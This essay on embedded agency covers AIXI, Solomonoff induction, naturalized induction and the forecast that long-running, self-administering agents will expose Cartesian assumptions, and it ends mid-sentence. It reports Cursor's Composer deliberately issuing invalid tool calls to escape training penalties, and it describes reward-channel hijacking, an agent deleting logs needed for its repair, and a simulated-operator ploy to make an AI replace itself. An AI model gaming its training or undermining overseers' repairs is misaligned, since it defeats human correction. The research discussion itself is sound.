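# Whether embedded-agency problems grow as AI agents persist, keep learning and operate their own infrastructure

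## What it means for an agent to be part of the world it models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is physically part of the environment it models and acts on. Every real agent is embedded. A fever can alter a person's thinking, for example, and a computer program runs on a machine that someone can unplug. Much of the mathematical theory of ideal agents, however, treats the agent as separate from its environment. The study of embedded agency concerns the problems that arise in that theory when the agent is part of its environment. Researchers disagree about whether these problems will stay theoretical or become practical for AI systems that run for months, keep learning after release and administer their own machines.

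*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game works like a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her choice is a fact about that world, her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of it, and events in it can change how she thinks.

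The wall between Alexei and his game is a Cartesian boundary, named after René Descartes, who held that mind and brain can each exist without the other. The only things that cross it are observations going in to the agent and actions coming out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* that a psychedelic mushroom violates this boundary, because it alters the computations that make up the eater's thinking as well as producing new sensations.

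### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Two idealized systems carry most of the discussion. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method of prediction. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the setting as a game of turns. The environment emits one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the predictor states how likely it is that the next bit will be a 1. The environment may be any computer program whatever. The predictor begins with all of them as hypotheses, discards those whose output contradicts the bits so far, and lets the survivors vote, with shorter programs getting heavier votes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a compact formula, which holds up to a constant factor:

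$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x$ is the string of bits seen so far, $U$ is a general-purpose computer, and $p$ runs over every program that makes $U$ print something beginning with $x$. The length of the program in bits is $\ell(p)$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs qualify, a 10-bit program that prints a 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. No physical computer can carry out the full sum, since it ranges over infinitely many programs and no general test can determine which of them will ever print the required string. Still, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if any computable probability rule generates the bits, this ideal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

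The Cartesian boundary arises because each program $p$ can only print bits, so no hypothesis in the sum describes a world that slows the predictor down, edits its memory or switches it off. Soares pictures the predictor as sealed except for one small slit through which sensory information arrives.

The predictor also relies on being bigger than its world, which an embedded agent cannot be. Shrinking it does not remove the difficulty. Soares considers a version restricted to programs below some length that take at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all those programs takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor's hypotheses therefore exclude every such world, and it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

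AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds a second slit for actions. It joins Solomonoff-style prediction to planning. At every step AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and it picks the action that promises the most total reward up to some final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant reproduce the definition in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

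The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each candidate environment $q$ now receives the agent's actions $a$ and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step $k$ to the end. The sums and maxima in front alternate over the future turns. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action in response. Hutter's own survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

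In this formula the boundary appears in two places. A candidate environment takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards, so it has no other way to touch the agent. Less obviously, the maxima for later steps take it for granted that the same undamaged maximizer will still be choosing at step $m$, whatever has happened in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter put the second point directly: AIXI's policy is fixed, and no event in the environment overwrites it. (Other researchers have since built variants of AIXI that predict their own actions as well.)

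### Naturalized induction

Naturalized induction, the alternative to Solomonoff's setting, is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and the computation doing the learning. It has no agreed solution. Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted a scoring rule for such learners as exact as the one in Solomonoff's setting, but faced three obstacles.

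One problem is specifying the list of possible worlds. It should include only worlds that contain the learner, and nobody had a precise account of what it takes for one computation to contain another. Success is also hard to define. A learner inside the world might build itself a new sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them more predictable, and it is unclear whether either should raise its score. Finally, the rule needs a way to favor simple worlds, but simplicity, which has a clear meaning for programs, is much less clear when applied to possible realities.

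Soares's Heating Up game is a situation that AIXI's framework cannot express. An agent faces a box of prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take ten, but cracking the box requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome therefore depends on how hard the agent's hardware works while it is deciding. AIXI's candidate environments receive only a list of actions as input, so they cannot take the processor's heat into account.

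Rob Bensinger explained the same problem for a wider audience in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) recasts the Cartesian picture as two machines, Alice and Everett, that trade bits on paper tapes. Alice can work out that Everett repeats whatever she writes, or that he always writes the opposite. She cannot form the hypothesis that Everett will scribble on the tape she uses for her calculations, or smash her flat. A real AI built like Alice could not represent a pill that erases its memories, although people find that idea easy to understand.

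Bensinger proposes that an agent use bridge hypotheses, which are revisable guesses about how its internal data correspond to physical states of the world, including its own hardware. An earlier post in the series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, describes a hypothetical AI that puts its own circuits under a microscope and finds transistors with positive and negative voltages. The AI would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its internal data. Programmers could write in a fixed answer, but it would fail if the hardware later changed. Bridge hypotheses can also be too flexible. A learner free to attach any experience to any atom could fit its data to a universe consisting of a single apricot. In 2014 Bensinger considered it an unsolved problem how bridge hypotheses should work, even in principle.

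### The anvil problem and two other symptoms

Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* names three ways a Cartesian agent would go wrong: immortalism, preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement. All three are arguments about what AIXI's formula implies, and nobody can run AIXI to check them.

Immortalism produces the best-known example, the anvil problem. This is the worry that an agent that does not represent itself as part of the world will destroy its own hardware without expecting any harm. If someone built AIXI, put it in charge of a robot body and rewarded it for scientific discovery, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI would evaluate this experiment like any other, by predicting the observations and rewards that follow. It might predict that it will go on seeing the laboratory, perhaps more clearly without the dirty camera lens.

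Bensinger's claim that death lies outside AIXI's hypotheses is a little too strong. Wyeth and Hutter explain that interaction may end at a finite time, and that the probabilities in the theory leave a gap to allow for it. Some candidate programs do stop printing. But a program that prints normally for years and then stops when an anvil fills the camera's view will usually be longer than one that carries on. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, and an agent that has never died has no data favoring the longer one, so it will usually expect to survive.

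Preference solipsism means that AIXI's goals concern only its own inputs. The reward is a number that arrives through the input channel, so the surest way to a high total is to take control of whatever sends the number. Soares describes an agent that earns reward when smiling faces appear on its video feed. A capable agent would place a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and guard it. Unlike the anvil case, this is not a mistake by the formula's standard. The boundary does not make this behavior inevitable. In the discussion under *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger mentions a variant by Alex Mennen that keeps the boundary but has preferences about the environment itself.

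The lack of self-improvement comes from those later maxima in the formula. AIXI can learn that there is a computer in the room and predict what a camera will show if someone doubles its memory. It cannot connect the extra memory with better decisions, because the formula already assumes that every future decision will be the best possible. Bensinger argues that sensors aimed at its own circuits would not help, because AIXI would predict the readings correctly and still calculate its future actions as though its memories were safe from damage. His post also includes an imaginary defender's reply that well-chosen rewards could teach such an agent to avoid harm.

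### How an embedded agent differs from AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as a good theory of Alexei and ask what a theory of Emmy would have to cover. They name four differences:

- An embedded agent has no fixed input and output channels. AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into a function, but Emmy's action is itself part of the world, and a copy of her elsewhere may be making the same decision. Self-knowledge makes matters worse. If Emmy is certain that she will not take some action, its probability is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from it divides zero by zero.
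- It is smaller than its environment. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules out the false ones. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about a world that includes her.
- It can reason about itself and change itself. It then has to judge whether a change will really be an improvement, and whether its goals will survive.
- It consists of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world. Parts can break, and they can work at cross purposes, as when an agent starts a subprocess to raise money and the subprocess pursues money at the expense of everything else.

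Demski and Garrabrant stress that these differences are connected. For instance, an agent can rebuild itself only because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which make it unclear what counts as the agent's output.

### Three changes in how AI agents run

An episodic chat model comes fairly close to Alexei's position. It is a language model with fixed weights (the numbers set in training) that receives text and produces text, and the system discards its state when a conversation ends.

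*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design of a language-model agent as a learned model joined to a runtime, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, stores its memory, runs its tools and restarts it. The model writes a request, such as a command to run some code, and the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the model's next prompt. This cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The paper's "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the model and the runtime, whereas the Cartesian boundary separates the whole agent from the world. The model's weights, the memory files, the runtime and the host machine are all physical, and an event in the world can alter any of them.

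The dispute about embedded agency concerns three changes to this arrangement.

An agent is persistent if it carries state and unfinished goals across sessions, restarts or months of running. One example is a bookkeeping agent that closes a shop's accounts every month using notes it saved in earlier months.

Continual learning means lasting updates to an agent's weights, stored text or tools during deployment. For example, a customer-service agent might draft replies for staff to correct. If its operator uses each day's corrections to adjust the weights overnight, a slightly different model drafts replies the next morning. Saving a written rule after each correction would also count.

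Infrastructure access is permission to act on the processes, files, configuration or machines that keep the agent running. For example, a company might ask an agent to free up space on a crowded server that also holds the agent's own memory and runtime, and let it delete files and restart programs there. Deleting the wrong folder would be a self-affecting action, which is one that changes the agent's own memory, weights, runtime or host. Whether the agent recognizes that the action affects itself depends on its self-model, which is what it represents, correctly or not, about its own processes, memory, weights and host.

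## The forecast that chat models hide these problems and long-running agents will not

Enormous numbers of people use chat models even though no one has solved naturalized induction. Perhaps the theoretical problems were never serious. Or perhaps a chat model happens to work under conditions close to those AIXI's formula assumes, so the problems have had little chance to appear. On this view, they will become practical problems as developers remove those conditions.

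No single author appears to have set out the whole forecast. Researchers have argued for parts of it in work on memory, on training models on their own conversations, or on ideal agents, and its strongest form has to be put together from those parts.

### Why a chat model nearly fits the Cartesian picture

A language model with fixed weights resembles AIXI in having a fixed policy, the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such models as functions whose output depends only on the input, with no memory kept between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because software feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one. Access to tools did not by itself end the resemblance to AIXI. According to *Memory as Asset* (2026), the behavior of early agents such as AutoGPT, which split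 a goal into tasks and used tools to carry them out, depended only on the current prompt and a limited window of text.

The other conditions also nearly hold. AIXI plans from a complete and accurate history, and a chat model usually has access to the full conversation. The chat model acts only by producing text. A user may follow its advice, but a paragraph about baking bread cannot change the model's weights or shut down its server. The model also usually keeps running until the last step, as AIXI's formula assumes its agent will, because sessions are short and the operator's staff maintain the machines. If the model makes an error, such as accepting a user's false claim, the reset removes it along with the rest of the conversation.

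Under these conditions a mistaken self-model costs almost nothing. A model that represented itself as indestructible could give the same bread recipe as one with an accurate picture of its servers. Years of trouble-free chats are therefore weak evidence about how either would behave elsewhere. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a model has an adequate self-model, $B$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $r$ the record of its chats. Bayes' rule gives

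$$\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(B\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both kinds of model would have produced the same record, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and the record barely changes the odds.

A commenter on LessWrong made a related complaint in a debate about the state of alignment research. Someone had criticized theorists for assuming unlimited computing power or a strict boundary around the agent, and the commenter replied that machine learning routinely makes the same assumptions. The commenter added that people on the forum had spent years pointing out that embedded agency matters, but practitioners had dismissed them because the boundary works well enough for tasks like predicting the next word. This is one side's account of the other, and it identifies no particular practitioner. If this account is fair, the practitioners were right about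 the systems they had, and the dispute is over whether their experience applies to different kinds of systems.

The fit was never perfect, even for chat. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) points out that a language model's output becomes part of its own input, and compares this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. A chat model is also far smaller than the world it describes, and resetting it does not change that. The forecast is therefore about the boundary and changes to the agent, and does not imply that chat models hide every problem on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

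Persistence, continual learning and infrastructure access each remove part of the protection that a chat model has:

| Change | Cartesian assumption it breaks | Problem for a learner inside the world | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The agent's history is complete and accurate, and errors end with the session | Working out how its own records came about, and what its later self will do with them | A guess saved as a note returns months later as a fact |
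| Continual learning | The policy is fixed | Predicting a world in which its actions help determine its future policy | Behavior that distorts the training signal becomes a habit |
| Infrastructure access | Actions affect the agent only by changing what it observes | Locating itself among the files and processes it can see, and predicting effects on its own computation | The agent deletes its memory or stops its own runtime during a routine task |

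### Persistence: records and the future self

Developers have good reasons to do away with resets. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that debugs a large program over a week of sessions. Without memory, it relearns the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. Even a simple memory lets it avoid fixes that have already failed. But the memory will also preserve false lessons unless something filters them out.

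The theoretical difficulty is that a stored record is a physical object with a history of its own. AIXI works directly from its true history, $h$. A persistent agent has only a record, $m$, and to predict what comes next it would have to average over the histories that might have produced the record:

$$P(\text{next}\mid m)=\sum_h P(\text{next}\mid h,m)\,P(h\mid m), \qquad P(h\mid m)\propto P(m\mid h)\,P(h)$$

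$P(m\mid h)$ is the probability that record $m$ would exist if history $h$ had occurred. To estimate it, the agent needs a theory of its own memory that covers what it tends to write down, what the runtime cuts when it shortens old notes, and who else can edit the file. This theory is a bridge hypothesis in Bensinger's sense because it connects the agent's internal data to events in the world. An agent that reads its notes as plain observations in effect sets $P(m\mid h)$ to 1 for histories that match the notes and to 0 for all others.

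In January, the shop's bookkeeping agent has to guess whether a supplier bills in euros or dollars. It chooses euros with 60 percent confidence. In a chat, that guess would have disappeared the same day, but the agent saves "euros" in a note and follows it in February, so February's accounts also show euros. If the agent later treats each month's accounts as independent evidence, as strong as the original guess, six months of entries raise its confidence to 92 percent. The correct figure is still 60 percent, because every entry comes from the same guess.

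The agent also has to consider who will read its notes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent has no special relationship to its future self, which is just another part of the environment. If it wants its later choices to serve its present goals, it has to arrange that as it would anything else. Keeping its own goals stable is therefore the same problem as building a successor that shares them. When the bookkeeping agent writes instructions in December for its January session, it is delegating work to a system that will have different information and perhaps a different underlying model.

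Demski calls the formal version of this the tiling problem and describes it in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the research. A predecessor decides whether to modify a successor, and the two are usually the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both predecessor and successor have those properties, no modification will remove them. The hard part is trusting a more capable successor, which will do things its predecessor could not have worked out. It is easy to trust an agent when one can predict its every action.

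Demski also concedes that tiling results are very theoretical and far from offering non-obvious practical advice. Developers may therefore get little help from the existing theory even if persistence does make the problem practical. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* raises a similar worry less formally, arguing that an agent's effective goals may change as it accumulates beliefs.

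### Continual learning: from deployment back into training

The most explicit early forecast was about how a model's outputs get back into its training data. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) objected to the common picture of language models as passive predictors. Text from a model ends up on web pages, and people carry out plans it has suggested. If a model finds an especially good way to explain a formula, users may learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next training run then includes those pages and reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. This can happen even if the model has no intentions. In 2023 the loop was slow because developers trained new models only occasionally and on old data, but Kulveit and Hadshar forecast that it would close.

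Kulveit and Hadshar called it "borderline obvious" that models act on the world, were moderately confident that the loop would close, and labeled their account of the consequences speculative.

Kulveit and colleagues then listed three routes by which the loop might close, from loosest to tightest:

- A model's published outputs end up in the training data of the next generation.
- Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it, which means adjusting its existing weights with further training.
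- Developers update the model continuously, using its outputs and users' responses directly as the training signal.

By a tighter loop they meant a shorter delay, more weights in common between successive versions, and a larger share of training data from the model's own interactions. They expected developers to tighten it because customers want models that adapt quickly.

At least one company now runs something close to the tightest version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' interactions with the current version. It turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result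 and releases it if the tests find no significant regression, all in about five hours. Kulveit and colleagues had put the usual interval at about a year, but they were describing new generations of models, while Cursor is adjusting an existing one. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

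It also produced the kind of failure one would expect from the forecast. Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as a request to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores +1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts for nothing. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of success then scores $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. An invalid call is therefore the better choice whenever Composer is more likely to fail than succeed.

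In AIXI's formula, an action can raise or lower the reward, but it cannot determine whether the agent learns from what happened. Composer's broken calls did determine whether it learned. Composer did not need a self-model to learn to make them, because training strengthened whatever had kept bad scores away. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written.

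Cursor's engineers fixed both faults. They began counting broken calls as failures, and they changed the scoring after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more places to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work does not get done. The case gives some support to both sides, since a broken Cartesian assumption led to a new kind of fault in a working product, but ordinary engineering fixed it.

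A slower feedback loop at OpenAI took longer to diagnose. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which it had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to its reuse of text from earlier models to train later ones, and it found many examples containing the word in GPT-5.5's training data. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

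The reused text came from training runs, so the episode is evidence of a loop between generations of models, not of one that passes through the public. The habit was mostly harmless, but the next model had already absorbed it by the time people understood it.

### Infrastructure access: actions that reach the agent

A chat model's output affects the world through a person who reads it. An agent with infrastructure access issues commands, and some of them can affect the machinery that runs it. Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out why a server is slow. The agent lists the running programs and sees that most of the memory is being used by one it doesn't recognize, which is its own runtime. If the agent stops that program, it will observe nothing afterward, because the runtime delivers its observations. A Cartesian planner would treat stopping the program as an ordinary action and expect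 to observe that memory is now free.

General knowledge about computers would not prevent this. An agent might be able to explain that AI agents run as processes and still not know that it depends on process 4127 on this machine. The usual design of agents makes that kind of knowledge scarce. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a design in which the runtime controls permissions, stopping rules and the format of saved memory, and the model sees them only if the runtime writes them into the prompt. An engineer can solve this case by adding the process number to the prompt, but designers can supply such information only if they understand which variables matter, as the paper observes in a more general setting.

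The same paper says that small changes to a prompt template, or to how the runtime formats memory, can substantially change a model's behavior even when the task stays the same. Infrastructure access would make this weakness more serious, because an agent that can edit the template or the memory format can change its own policy without changing its weights. For example, an agent asked to shorten some long configuration files, one of which holds its own instructions, may cut a line it relied on. The next session will start from the shorter version, with no record of the deleted line.

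Soares's Heating Up game has a practical counterpart here too. An agent that runs a demanding analysis to find out why a server is overloaded adds to the load it is measuring, and a more thorough analysis will distort the measurement more.

### Why the changes would compound

The forecast does not require agents to become worse at reasoning about themselves. Suppose an agent makes one serious error about itself in every thousand sessions. With resets, each error spoils one session, or 0.1 percent of the work. If errors persist and nobody repairs them, the chance that the agent is carrying at least one after $n$ sessions is

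$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

which reaches 63 percent after a thousand sessions.

Repair greatly reduces the long-run share of sessions affected by errors. If a person or program has a 10 percent chance per session of finding and removing an agent's error, that share is $0.001/(0.001+0.1)$, or about 1 percent. This is ten times the figure for a chat model but far from catastrophic. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether repair keeps pace with new errors.

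Persistence, continued learning and control of infrastructure affect one another, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it will. A person can read a false note the agent has saved and delete it. If the operator trains the model on sessions that relied on the note, the error also enters the weights, where it is much harder to find. If the agent administers its own host, it can delete the logs and backups someone would need for the repair.

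The forecast depends on developers moving toward integrated agents, which take over more of their own memory, decisions and adaptation. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the location of control as a design choice. Developers can instead offer "bounded services," in which a model plans or checks work while people and institutions keep the power to act. According to the paper, integrated agents are likely to be more robust where feedback is plentiful, but harder to constrain and audit.

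### Who has argued for the forecast

A 2026 LessWrong post about language models and embedded agency comes closest to stating this forecast in full. Its author writes as a newcomer to the field and invites corrections. The post applies Demski and Garrabrant's four differences to language models. It argues that the Cartesian boundary holds cleanly within a single session, because training is over and the conversation serves as a small environment of its own. It says the boundary is less clear across sessions, because companies train later models on users' conversations and the models' answers influence what people do. The author expects the Cartesian picture to become less accurate as models gain richer tools and the loop between training and deployment tightens. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiments. Most of the post is about whether language models can ever come with formal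 safety guarantees, and it does not work through the case of an agent that runs its own host.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Google, make a more technical argument in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their work is some evidence against the complaint that practitioners ignore the subject. They call the embedded viewpoint a practical correction as well as a conceptual one. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows stable rules and that the agent's policy is separate from it. Both assumptions fail when the environment contains other learners, particularly when some are copies of the same model. Two identical copies that must each choose whether to cooperate will make the same choice, but an agent that treats its own decision as separate from the world cannot use that fact. The number of related agents at work would therefore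 be another reason to expect these problems, independent of how long any one agent runs.

The LessWrong essay *Does Robust Agency Require a Self* argues that an agent in a disruptive or hostile environment must actively maintain a self distinct from its surroundings. If that is right, a long-running agent cannot assume it has a boundary between itself and its environment, but it may be able to build one.

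Kulveit and colleagues also predict that an agent that acts and then observes the results should learn more about itself as the loop between action and observation tightens. They compare this to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is their own body. A description of their hair color would help, and waving a hand would also work very well. The changes that expose an agent's poor self-model may therefore also supply the data to improve it.

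## The reply that agents learn about themselves from data

The first skeptical reply to the forecast is that an agent can learn everything it needs to know about itself from data, as it learns about anything else, because its processor, memory files and runtime are objects in the world. A person can find their own body on a wall of security screens by waving a hand, without any theory of the self. Similarly, a learner good enough to manage a company's servers should be able to work out which of them it runs on.

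According to a comment by Cole Wyeth under *The Problem with AIXI*, Marcus Hutter holds a version of this view about AIXI. In Wyeth's summary, AIXI would form a self-model by watching its actions through its camera, much as people writing on paper can see the words appear and their own hand holding the pen. The model would cover AIXI's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the action signals.

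An anonymous AIXI specialist, whose comments Bensinger published, added that AIXI's hypotheses can include damage to its hardware. For example, if choosing the first action had the effect of the second from step 718 onward, AIXI would see the wrong arm move and could learn the new rule, as long as the rule is computable. The specialist also thought it unfair to blame AIXI for not knowing about anvils before it has any evidence of them, since no learner would.

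### Electrodes and anvils

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could discover that its thinking is physical, as people can when an electrode in the brain changes what someone does. In an essay on LessWrong, Wyeth traces the disagreement to AIXI's behavior "off-policy", that is, after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. AIXI's definition determines what it does only after histories that its own choices can produce.

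Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm and chooses "left", but an engineer's electrode changes the signal to "right". The most direct extension of AIXI records "right" in the history and plans from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The watcher learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves. Likewise, the recorded action matches the arm's movement, so AIXI sees no discrepancy to explain and does not learn that interfering with its circuits changes its behavior.

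Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. It keeps only the percepts $e$ (the observations and rewards) and recomputes, step by step, what AIXI's policy $\pi$ would have chosen:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The reconstructed history now contains the choice "left" followed by a picture of the arm moving right. AIXI has hypotheses that account for the mismatch, because a candidate environment can respond to an action in any computable way.

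Wyeth proves that this version handles interference as well as ordinary AIXI handles anything else. If a computable rule $f$ alters the revised agent's actions, the agent receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would when acting undisturbed in an environment that has $f$ built into its rules.

The argument that applies this theorem to the anvil problem is informal. In it, engineers let AIXI learn about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in harmless ways before giving it powerful actuators. AIXI comes to favor hypotheses in which physical contact with a certain box disrupts its actions. It then predicts that a falling anvil would have permanent effects of this kind, perhaps followed by zero reward forever, so it decides against the experiment. AIXI still cannot represent the idea that its choices depend on the box.

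Pain could help AIXI early in its learning. In the essay's discussion, one commenter pointed out that pain stops people from damaging their bodies whatever they believe about souls, and asked what AIXI's equivalent would be. Wyeth replied that anyone who builds AIXI has to specify its rewards anyway, so they could fit its robot body with sensors that lower the reward when harm is near. AIXI could then learn to avoid whatever triggers this signal long before it understood what the signal meant. Another commenter objected that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves and die from stunts or neglected wounds, so the human example does not show that learning works without pain. Wyeth agreed that something like pain seems wise. Without it, engineers would have to protect AIXI until it knew enough to protect itself.

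The argument depends on a very good physical approximation of AIXI, careful engineers, and harmless tampering that resembles the dangerous kind closely enough for the agent to learn the right lesson from it. The agent must also recompute its past choices correctly. Wyeth notes that an approximation that gains computing power might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference. Continual learning would make this problem common, because a model whose weights changed overnight may recompute yesterday's decisions differently even though nobody tampered with them.

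### Cartesian agents that learn to be physicalists

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has suggested another way for an agent to outgrow its Cartesian starting point. The suggestion came up in a debate about whether Solomonoff's way of weighting hypotheses is "malign", an argument that abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments*, traces to Paul Christiano. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes the danger that an AI might come to believe it is in a simulation whose operators control everything it will see. The operators could predict its observations accurately until a critical moment, then promise a wonderful outcome if it replaces itself with a program of their choosing. By the time the promise proved false, the replacement would be running.

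Kosoy's theory is meant to prevent this by starting the agent with physicalist hypotheses, which describe a world that contains the agent's computation. But Kosoy also allows that a Cartesian agent might learn physicalism. One of its hypotheses could be a complete reasoner that thinks in physical terms, and the agent would come to rely on that reasoner if it predicted well.

This does not work for AIXI. The hypothesis would have to include AIXI's source code, which would be infinitely long because AIXI is uncomputable. An agent that can run programs on a computer as part of its reasoning might be able to use a short version of itself instead. Kosoy sees two drawbacks. The inner reasoner has to be computationally simpler than the agent that contains it, and it might have goals of its own, which could be worse than the original problem. In both the debate and the interview, Kosoy described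 the idea as unsettled.

Another participant in the debate doubted that the human genome contains a particular rule for connecting experiences to matter. If people have such rules, they seem to get them from learning, data and feedback. Kosoy wondered whether people do reason about physics in this indirect and inefficient way, and whether this might explain why civilization took so long to start doing science properly.

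### Children who stay safe until they learn

Bensinger argued that people avoid dropping anvils on their heads partly because they reason as parts of nature. A commenter called Cyan replied that Cyan's own children would long ago have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them.

Bensinger agreed that the right kind of reasoning would not be enough without good data. He said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began with no conception of death but eventually arrived at one. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AIXI could develop that conception. More data would help someone who drops an anvil because they have never seen an accident, but Bensinger thought AIXI was more like someone who drops it because of a built-in assumption. Another commenter, V_V, thought that people learn about such dangers through both innate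 expectations and tutoring, and that something similar could in principle work for AIXI.

The imaginary debate in Bensinger's post uses a cliff to test the idea of tutoring AIXI. Trainers could lower AIXI's reward a little each time it approaches the edge. That might keep it away from cliffs altogether, but it would not prepare it to rescue mountain climbers, where one wrong movement could be fatal. AIXI might also notice that its reward drops only when a trainer's hand is near the button. Once the trainer left, it could test the edge, receive no punishment, and conclude that the edge was safe, because it had learned about the trainer's behavior and not about the danger of falling. Parents face the same problem, but a child can come to understand the reason for the rule.

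### Why survivors underestimate the danger

The main objection to the reply that agents learn about themselves from data is that an agent never observes what happens after its own destruction. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out the consequences for AIXI.

They begin with the gap that AIXI's theory leaves for interaction to end: an environment's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

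$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the chosen action, and $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ assigns to percept $e$. If an environment assigns 60 percent probability to a quiet room and 30 percent to an alarm, the missing 10 percent is the chance of death.

They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. This helps the reply that agents learn about themselves from data, because an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

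However, because death has a fixed value of zero, whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on the sign of its rewards. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, but here it can reverse them. An agent that knows its environment and earns between 0 and 1 at each step will avoid certain death whenever it has an alternative worth more than zero. If every reward is negative instead, it will choose certain death at the first opportunity, because zero is now the best result available. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous.

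The same result complicates using pain to teach an agent caution. If penalties push the agent's expected future reward below zero, it will prefer destruction to continued operation. Engineers would need to teach caution by reducing a positive reward without making the total negative.

AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and its own survival misleads it. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two worlds that differ only in that one of them kills it with 10 percent probability at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are

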